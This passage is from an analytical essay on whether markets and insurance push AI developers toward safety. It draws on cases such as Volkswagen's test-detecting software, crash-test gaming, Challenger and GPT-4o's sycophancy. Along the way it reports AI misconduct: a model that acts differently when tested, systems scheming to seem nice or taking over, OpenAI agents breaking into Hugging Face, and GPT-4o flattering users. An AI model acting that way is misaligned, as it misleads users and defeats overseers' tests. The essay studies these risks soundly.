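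For advanced AI, Trout recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophes. The cover would come from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, so that each developer would have a financial interest in how carefully its rivals worked. Trout would also bar developers from relying on an insurer they own, because they would still bear the risk. Trout thinks this arrangement is unlikely to appear unless governments require it. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

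The present market is far from providing such cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, one four-thousandth of the $200 billion in the example. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Before selling its shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurance has already fallen short in a more ordinary case, as it did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

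Many insurers are withdrawing from AI risks instead of pricing them. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard clauses in ordinary business policies that exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some policies designed specifically for AI exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. That fits Gooen's expectation that opacity is a commercial disadvantage. But such a clause, read strictly, might exclude most language models now on sale, so it protects the insurer without showing which models are safer.

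Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell special insurance policies to the major AI companies as a way to calm nervous regulators and investors. Even a policy that covers only a small part of the possible loss shows that an outsider has examined the risk and is willing to bear some of it. Insurers often do run simulations to see how frequently a system makes errors. But these tests are a poor guide to a disaster that has never happened, and an insurer with $50 million at stake has no financial reason to investigate a $1 trillion loss.

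Insurers also ask for documents such as test results, records of human oversight and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models). Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, explains that an insurer may treat statements in these documents as guarantees and refuse a claim if they prove false. This gives companies a useful incentive to describe their precautions accurately, but it may also lead them to promise less.

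### Does extra safety work add up?

If companies buy too little safety, charities and concerned researchers might try to supply the rest. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that much of this effort may change very little. A developer spends on safety until another dollar there brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on making its models more capable. Suppose it would have spent $100 million on training models not to take harmful actions, and a charity does $20 million of that work for it. The developer can then spend $80 million on that training and put the other $20 million into making its models more capable. The total amount of safety work stays the same, and the race speeds up slightly.

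Similarly, in Tsoy's model, the agencies cut back their own safety work by as much as the provider adds, so the chatbots are no safer until the provider supplies more safety than the agencies would have reached on their own. But the argument can fail in the same model, because research that makes safety training cheaper gives companies a reason to buy more of it. With β = 1, cutting the price λ to a quarter of its value doubles the level of safety an agency chooses. Outsiders therefore seem more likely to help by inventing cheaper methods than by doing a developer's routine work. The post itself makes exceptions for research with little commercial use, such as ambitious attempts at alignment, and for people inside companies who care about the result and refuse to cover up problems.

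The post's other argument is that society's caution works like a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies and governments more careful, which leads to fewer incidents, and then they relax again. According to the post, for example, companies have had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Caution may adjust late or too far, but it tends towards the level that seems right given the warnings people have seen. That level may be far too low if AI systems are scheming to seem nice.

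On this view, safety work that prevents alarming incidents may also prevent the caution that would have followed them. The post concludes that more warning signs would be welcome while AI systems are still too weak to take over the world, and that work which suppresses them may do slight harm. It recommends spending money on political advocacy and on ways to verify an international treaty. Letting incidents happen is risky. They would hurt real people, governments might respond badly, and a small incident that leads to better safeguards could be more useful than the larger one it prevents, as the post partly acknowledges. Incidents also can't be relied on to prompt caution once a system is able to take over, because the first visible sign of poor safety might then be the takeover itself. The post treats the timing of that point as unknown but possibly soon.

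## What happened in other industries that sold hazardous products?

Tobacco companies, carmakers and airlines have sold hazardous products for much longer than AI developers have, and they too have had to calm worried customers and regulators. Sometimes they made the product safer, but sometimes they improved only its test results, and outsiders took years to find out.

### Low-tar cigarettes

In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice could produce tumours. The findings frightened smokers, and many quit. Tobacco companies responded by adding filters and lowering the amount of tar their cigarettes gave off in a laboratory test. Over about 50 years, the measured tar from American cigarettes fell by more than 60 per cent. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), the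 disease risks of smoking did not fall with it.

The test used a smoking machine, which took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette burned down to a set length. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices American advertising, accepted the method in 1966. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2008), the Commission wanted a standard way to compare brands and knew that the machine did not smoke as people do.

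People smoke largely for nicotine. A smoker who gets too little of it takes bigger or more frequent puffs, inhales more deeply or lights another cigarette. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, a smoker who makes up the nicotine also takes in more tar. Tobacco companies understood this early on, and they also found that smokers stopped buying cigarettes that really did deliver less nicotine. They therefore developed cigarettes that gave a low reading on the testing machine but a much larger dose to anyone who puffed harder. Some had tiny holes in the paper around the filter. In the machine, air came in through the holes and diluted the smoke, but a smoker's lips or fingers could easily cover them.

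Researchers found the gap by measuring smokers as well as cigarettes. For *Doses of Nicotine and Lung Carcinogens Delivered to Cigarette Smokers*, they recorded how 133 people puffed, and those who smoked low-yield brands took puffs of 48.6 millilitres on average, well above the machine's 35. Others measured cotinine, a substance that the body makes from nicotine and that stays in the blood for many hours. Benowitz (2001), in *Compensatory Smoking of Low-Yield Cigarettes*, gives a formula for how far smokers make up for a weaker cigarette:

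*C* = 1 − log(*m*₂/*m*₁) / log(*y*₂/*y*₁)

Here *y* is the machine's reading and *m* is the smoker's cotinine level, before (1) and after (2) a change of brand. *C* is 0 if the smoker's intake falls in proportion to the reading, and 1 if it doesn't fall at all. In one experiment, smokers switched from cigarettes with an average nicotine reading of 1.0 milligram to ones averaging 0.4. Their cotinine fell from 252 to about 189 nanograms per millilitre. The reading dropped by 60 per cent but their intake by only 25 per cent, so *C* was about 0.69. In another experiment, 11 smokers on a hospital ward took in about as much nicotine from a 0.4-milligram brand as from a 1.0-milligram one.

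Smokers do not always compensate fully for lower yields. The Japanese study *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake* found that smokers of 0.1-milligram brands had a little over half the cotinine of people whose brands averaged 1.1 milligrams, whereas the yields on the packets implied one-eleventh. There is also some evidence that tar levels affect the risk of disease. A review of older research, *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, found a 42 per cent higher risk of lung cancer among smokers of the highest-tar cigarettes than among smokers of the lowest. But people who choose low-tar brands may differ in other ways, and only half of the estimates adjusted for any other aspect of smoking.

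Even a slightly less toxic cigarette can do harm if it persuades people to keep smoking. The National Cancer Institute reports that many smokers chose low-tar brands instead of quitting, which would have reduced their risk far more. This is very close to what Trim fears from AI companies, though cigarettes had the added difficulty that customers rejected the less hazardous version because it had less of what they were buying. The Federal Trade Commission withdrew its guidance on tar and nicotine claims in 2008, after 42 years, over the objections of the four largest American manufacturers.

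### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for "clean" cars to sell in the United States, and realised that it could not meet the stricter American emissions limits due the next year. They wrote software that could recognise an official emissions test, according to a criminal complaint reported by Automotive Fleet. Regulators run that test on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the company sold about 590,000 of them in the country.

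Volkswagen drivers had no way of noticing that their cars polluted more on the road than in emissions tests. The cars ran well, and the harm fell on whoever breathed the air, so this was an externality as well as a fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by comparing emissions in tests with emissions on the road. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that Volkswagen first denied using software to cheat the tests, then admitted it in September 2015, and that employees kept deleting evidence even after the admission. The scheme lasted more than nine years, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*.

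Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties for cheating on emissions tests, on top of an earlier settlement of $15 billion. The cost would have bankrupted many firms, but Volkswagen had $33 billion in cash. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an If Anyone Builds It web page accompanying a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that cutting corners is often competitive, since Volkswagen remained a giant of its industry after being caught. Its survival shows that customers and competitors will not necessarily drive a cheating company out of business, though one case doesn't prove that cheating is profitable.

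The parallel in AI is a model that can tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that detected emissions tests, which left plans and messages for prosecutors to find. An AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, in which case no employee would have a deliberate deception to confess.

### The untested side of the car

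American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a rigid barrier with only a quarter of its front. At first about 10 per cent of the vehicles rated good and 40 per cent rated poor. By 2016 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models in response.

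The crash test always put the barrier on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many have no front passenger. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. One would have rated good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the passenger's space than into the driver's, and the door came open. Some vehicles looked the same on both sides but performed differently, and the engineers suspected that the makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only.

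The same study notes that the RAV4 did well on both sides in an older test, in which 40 per cent of the car's front hits the barrier. Many models are sold around the world, and countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and it tested one side. For each test, Toyota had therefore mainly protected the sides that somebody tested.

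This was not fraud, and IIHS had even encouraged manufacturers to improve the driver's side first if that meant they could fix more cars sooner. The improvements also protected drivers. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with good ratings were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with poor ones. The easiest way to do well in a crash test is to build a car that holds up in real crashes, whereas designing cigarettes to score well on the smoking machine did little for smokers.

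The gap was easy to close once IIHS had found it. From the 2018 model year, a car needed a decent result on the passenger's side to win the institute's top award, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. By 2023, nearly every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides.

### Airlines and the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial flying is the usual example of a dangerous business that became very safe. In the 15 years to the end of 2024, no crash of an American airline's passenger jet killed more than one person. Passengers cannot judge how well an airline maintains its engines, but they hear about crashes, and so do regulators and rival airlines. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the industry and the regulator, and publishes its findings. Crews can also report their mistakes anonymously and without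 blame, so the industry can learn from errors that did not cause a crash.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a major recent failure of this system. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces it to competition. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also spared airlines the cost of retraining their pilots in simulators. But the new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software (MCAS) that could push the nose down.

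Boeing first intended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, for rare, steep climbs. During development, Boeing gave the software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A congressional investigation later found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly, killing 346 people.

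Airlines wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without expensive retraining, and Boeing's effort to provide one helped create the hazard. After the planes crashed, investigators could identify the fault. Regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and kept it grounded until Boeing changed it.

### When danger comes to seem normal

Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating, but Barkett and colleagues are more interested in organisations whose staff sincerely believe a dangerous product is safe. They use the normalization of deviance, an idea the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the violation becomes the new norm.

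Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that the launch was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

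The shuttle's 24 previous flights had all brought their crews home, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it felt. If the risk of disaster had been 4 per cent per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38 per cent.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, information that does not reach the people who need it, and oversight that loses its independence. They find all four in AI development. Developers compete to release models quickly and may take a release without incident as proof that their tests work. Safety staff may raise concerns but lack the power to delay a launch, and companies largely define and carry out their own tests, much as Boeing did for the FAA.

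The NASA analogy explains quite well how honest people can misread a string of successes, but it is much weaker as a prediction that AI companies will have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous failures (the third is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island) and acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. NASA's engineers could take a seal out and measure the damage, whereas AI developers may not know which odd behaviour is the equivalent of a worn seal. That could make drift harder to notice, but it also makes it harder to show that drift is happening.

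Some differences also favour the developers. They employ many people to think about these risks, and some make safety part of their public image. NASA was also a government agency trying to keep to a schedule, so its failure is weak evidence about whether paying customers would have made it more careful. Barkett and colleagues suggest getting better evidence by looking at when companies revise their safety policies. The companies are probably learning if the changes follow new information about safety, but drift is the better explanation if the rules loosen whenever a competitor gets ahead.

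### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the closest of these cases to general-purpose AI, since software trained on large amounts of data makes the decisions. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's taxi business, citing the cost and growing competition, so the accident was probably only one reason for the closure.

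The woman was not a Cruise customer, and customers alone might have done little for her. The state could act because Cruise needed its permission to operate. But nobody outside the company could say whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. It could not give a crash rate, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive.

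Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports these crash rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

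The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have been expected to have 58.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rates by dividing the number of police-recorded crashes in the same areas by estimates of the miles people drive there. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate. They don't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are. They count a Waymo crash no matter who was at fault.

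The comparison has limits. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data do not include the time of day. The cities have little snow. The human average includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at their phones, so the figures do not measure how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

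IIHS checked an earlier, smaller set of Waymo's records, covering about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only those a person would normally report, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. The two analyses agree on injuries, so Waymo's figures are hard to dismiss as marketing. Of all these cases, this one fits Gooen's argument best, because the company needed the public to trust an alarming product and produced one that injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

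However, even 271 million miles of driving provide little evidence about very rare disasters. If the cars had a fault that caused a catastrophe once every billion miles on average, the chance of driving 271 million miles without one would be about 76 per cent.

### What kind of harm does the market reduce?

Four things about the harm help explain why some of these products became safer and others didn't: how often it happens, whether people can see it, whether they can trace it to the maker, and whether the company can survive it. The last two rows of the table apply the same tests to AI.

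| | Frequent? | Visible? | Traceable to the maker? | Survivable for the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low-tar cigarettes** | Yes | Only after decades | To smoking, but hardly to the design | Yes |
| **Volkswagen's diesels** | Yes | No | Only after road tests | Yes |
| **Untested side of the car** | No | Only in a crash | Only after extra tests | Yes |
| **Airliner crashes** | No, but small errors are | Yes | Usually | Usually |
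| **Driverless-car crashes** | Yes | Yes | Yes | For Waymo so far; Cruise closed |
| **Everyday chatbot errors** | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes |
| **AI catastrophe** | No | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | Probably not |

These are a few well-known cases, so the pattern is only suggestive. How often a product causes harm seems, by itself, to have little effect on whether companies make it safer. Volkswagen's cars polluted the air on every journey for years, and the company changed nothing until somebody measured the exhaust on the road. Airliner crashes are rare, but the industry has learned a lot from them because investigators can usually find the cause.

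Companies probably take the most care to prevent harm that would hurt them badly without destroying them. A company that expects to survive an accident has a reputation to protect, and it will still be there to pay the victims and fix the fault. But if it can survive too easily, the prospect of being caught may not worry it enough. A company that could never pay for the damage has the weak incentives of the judgment-proof developer.

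Everyday chatbot errors meet the four conditions fairly well. Millions of people use the same model, so a fault such as GPT-4o's flattery soon produces complaints, and the developer's name is on the product. The main exceptions are errors the user never notices, such as a plausible but wrong medical answer, and cases where several companies can blame one another. For most ordinary errors, though, there is good reason to expect the kind of improvement car buyers got.

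A rare catastrophe meets almost none of the conditions. A developer could sell a hazardous system for years without a bad result, and the first visible sign of danger might come too late. If several companies' models were involved, investigators might not be able to tell whose was responsible. The catastrophe might also destroy the developer, along with the courts and customers that were supposed to punish it.

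Aviation's methods could help prevent AI catastrophes if smaller incidents with the same causes come first, as seal erosion on earlier flights did before the Challenger disaster. Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. They recommend anonymous reporting of AI incidents and investigators who do not depend on developers for access. They also warn that people might be unable to recover from a large enough AI failure, or to understand it well enough to learn from it.

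## Do AI customers reward safety?

Daniela and Dario Amodei both say that businesses will pay for safe AI, and by 2025 Anthropic had many business customers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) cites figures that the companies gave investors that summer, which put Anthropic's API revenue at $3.1 billion and OpenAI's at $2.9 billion. Companies use an API to build somebody else's model into their own products, so most of this money comes from businesses. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the business market, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20 per cent. But Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the survey's reliability, noting that it has more than a million business customers. Anthropic says it has more than 300,000.

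### What businesses pay for

Some of these customers seem to have wanted safety. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at Salesforce, says the software company's clients, especially those in finance and health care, pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view.

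Many customers also believe that it is harder to push Claude into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a biological weapon. Leaked secrets would hurt a bank that bought the model, while a biological weapon would mostly hurt strangers, but the same defences can work against both. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen what people ask Claude and what it answers, so a bank that pays for Claude to protect its secrets also helps pay to protect strangers. A selfish buyer can therefore make a system less hazardous when the danger comes from people misusing it, but screening does much less about a model that pursues its own aims.

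But Kahn also writes that Claude wins business customers largely because it performs better than its rivals at tasks those customers care about, particularly coding. The drug company Novo Nordisk evaluated many models, then built a system around Claude that compiles clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some office software because it was better with spreadsheets and presentations. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that builds working apps, but kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. A company that cared mainly about safety would have less reason to pick a different model for each job. Anthropic also has a close partnership with Amazon, the largest cloud provider, which makes Claude easy to buy.

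It is hard to tell from these sales how much safety contributed, because Claude had a good reputation for both safety and coding. Better evidence would come from times when the safest model was not the most capable. Late in 2025, new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some coding tests, but Anthropic soon released a better one, so there was little time to see whether customers would leave. If safety drives sales, then among customers who use AI for similar work, Anthropic should have a bigger lead with banks and hospitals than with companies that have less to lose from a leak. Prices could be even better evidence. Kahn reports that most businesses will pay extra for even a slight advantage in accuracy on essential tasks. The Amodeis' claim would be much stronger if businesses also paid extra for slightly more safety when accuracy was equal.

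Safety and performance also overlap. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, which means it rarely makes things up and reliably follows instructions. A coding agent that does what its user asked is better aligned, in an everyday sense, than one that doesn't, and it is also easier to sell. Gooen could fairly count some of Claude's coding sales as support for the view that the market rewards alignment. But those sales are evidence only about the faults programmers run into at work, and programmers can't check how the same model would behave with far more power.

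Accounts differ on how much businesses ask about safety before they buy AI. ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* says that large companies now make stricter demands of their AI suppliers, and that reliability and openness about data are becoming conditions of sale. But Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that many decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. They also argue that buyers can't distinguish trustworthy AI from imitations, which makes its safety a credence good. Both accounts could be right, since a company can demand safety documents without being able to judge whether the product is safe.

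### What users said about GPT-4o

Private users can shape a model through their ratings, as they did with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several criteria, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added user ratings to the scoring and made some other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

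The expert testers who had doubts before the launch worried more about the model's tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no test for it, so the company had only a few experts' impressions to weigh against the good A/B results. It launched the model because users liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

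By the Sunday after the release, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had shown that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. It later restored the previous version.

So users had approved of the model in tests and complained about it within days of its release. These reactions are compatible because a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and a single compliment may be welcome. The fault becomes obvious only when the model praises everything, including bad ideas. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which meant that far more people could notice the problem after the release than during a small test.

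OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. If the company keeps the last promise, its testers can overrule what customers say they like.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and users who had grown very fond of the older model protested. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could keep it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In January, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". Their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's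 warmth.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it each day, which Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates at about 100,000 people. They complained that the newer model was colder, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health problems and discourage the sort of relationship some of them had formed with GPT-4o. One wrote that any model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman. Some users tried to build their own versions through the API, where GPT-4o remained available, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

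OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update of April 2025 months before the protests, so the protesters were not asking for it back. They were a tiny share of users, and OpenAI retired the model despite their objections. But they disliked some of the changes that OpenAI had made to protect people, and the company worked to make the replacements feel warmer. That warmth may make the models less accurate. In the study cited by Bengio and colleagues, language models that researchers trained to sound warm made more errors.

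### Do most people prefer flattery?

People who campaign to save a chatbot are not typical customers. Several teams have run controlled experiments on flattery with larger groups, mostly Americans recruited online. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers compared flattery with.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25 per cent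 more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, read a reply and wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. Whether people believed the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to their judgements of the conflict.

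This comparison was rather favourable to flattery. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good adviser wouldn't do that to everybody, so the experiment shows that people prefer support to condemnation, but not whether they prefer flattery to balanced advice. The researchers also report in the earlier version that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or unbiased about as often as the disapproving one, so many of them probably didn't realise that they were being flattered.

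In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the flattering one, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

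The same team ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, some of whom had 12 conversations with one of these chatbots. At the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot. That difference is small, since a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56 per cent of the time. The flattered group spent no less time with other people. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery may do less harm in ordinary use.

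People seem to stop rewarding flattery beyond a certain point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four personalities: one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, the model's default, one that was mildly sycophantic and one that was extremely sycophantic. They first tested how often each version ended with the right answer when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. The accuracy-first version did so 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

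The researchers then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the accurate version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. The more sycophantic versions did no better than the default. The researchers did not vary the accurate version's manner and its disagreement separately, so people may have been reacting more to its manner. If so, a developer might be able to improve the manner without losing accuracy. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve their emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

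Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give the most encouraging results. They had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investing, sharing money with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Each person said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to an AI before deciding. The ordinary AI was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for a person's first leaning than against it. Yet talking to it pulled people away from their first leanings on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Most of the 249 researchers asked to predict the results expected the opposite. Despite its sycophancy, the AI apparently told people enough that was new to change their minds.

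When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. People were also less willing to use it again, in a choice that could affect which help they later received, though the evidence for this is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared their ordinary AI with 54 other models from eight companies and found it about as sycophantic as average. They suggest that today's models may already flatter people about as much as people like.

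These experiments suggest that approval rises with flattery up to roughly the amount in current products, then levels off or falls. A developer whose model already flatters that much has no commercial reason to make it more or less sycophantic, and could lose customers by making it less so. Users may prefer more flattery when discussing personal problems than when discussing investments, where bad advice costs money. All this evidence comes from short trials with paid participants, so it is a better guide to first impressions than to what subscribers will keep paying for.

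Regular users also differ in their opinions of sycophantic chatbots. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among ChatGPT users. About 9 per cent of the discussions contained serious concerns, for example that the chatbot endorsed harmful thoughts or poor decisions. Other users valued the same behaviour as a kind of easily available therapy.

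### When comfort and safety conflict

A flattering model is both comfortable to use and harmful. Someone who asks whether to apologise to a friend, and is told there is nothing to apologise for, has no reason to be alarmed. They feel better and rate the answer highly. If the developer trains on that rating, the next model will be slightly more likely to give someone else the same answer. This can happen without anyone wanting a harmful product, and the developer may sincerely believe it is helping people.

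Part of the harm also falls on people who aren't the chatbot's customers. The friend who never gets an apology can't give the answer a thumbs-down. Trim's worry is therefore quite realistic for consumer chatbots, where pressure to please customers has already pushed OpenAI away from safety. OpenAI was able to reverse the change quickly because flattery is easy to recognise once people look for it.

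Dario Amodei's answer is to sell to businesses. He told Kahn that companies serving consumers tend to end up making money from attention through advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. He gave "AI girlfriends" and low-quality AI content as examples. He didn't object to such products in principle, but said "I'm not sure the incentives point toward the good way."

There is a good argument that AI customers reward safety. A company that buys a model for its analysts loses money if the model praises a bad forecast. The manager who chooses the model often isn't the person it flatters, and can compare its answers with what later happened. Employers also want their staff to finish their work, so they gain nothing from a chatbot that keeps people talking.

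But advertising does not explain what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI traced the problem partly to users' ratings, and a developer that trains on office workers' ratings could make the same mistake without selling ads. Many businesses also buy models to serve consumers. A companionship app company wants its users to come back every evening, so it may well prefer the more flattering model. Some users tried to rebuild GPT-4o through the same API that OpenAI sells to businesses. Amodei's argument is strongest when the business that pays for the model is also the one harmed by its bad advice.

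### Can investors tell the difference?

Investors could reward safety before customers do, by investing more in companies that take it seriously. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital investors, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. The investors expected such companies to avoid costly incidents and earn customers' trust. Yet only 27 per cent thought their firms had enough expertise in responsible AI, and 14 per cent rated their ability to assess AI risks as good.

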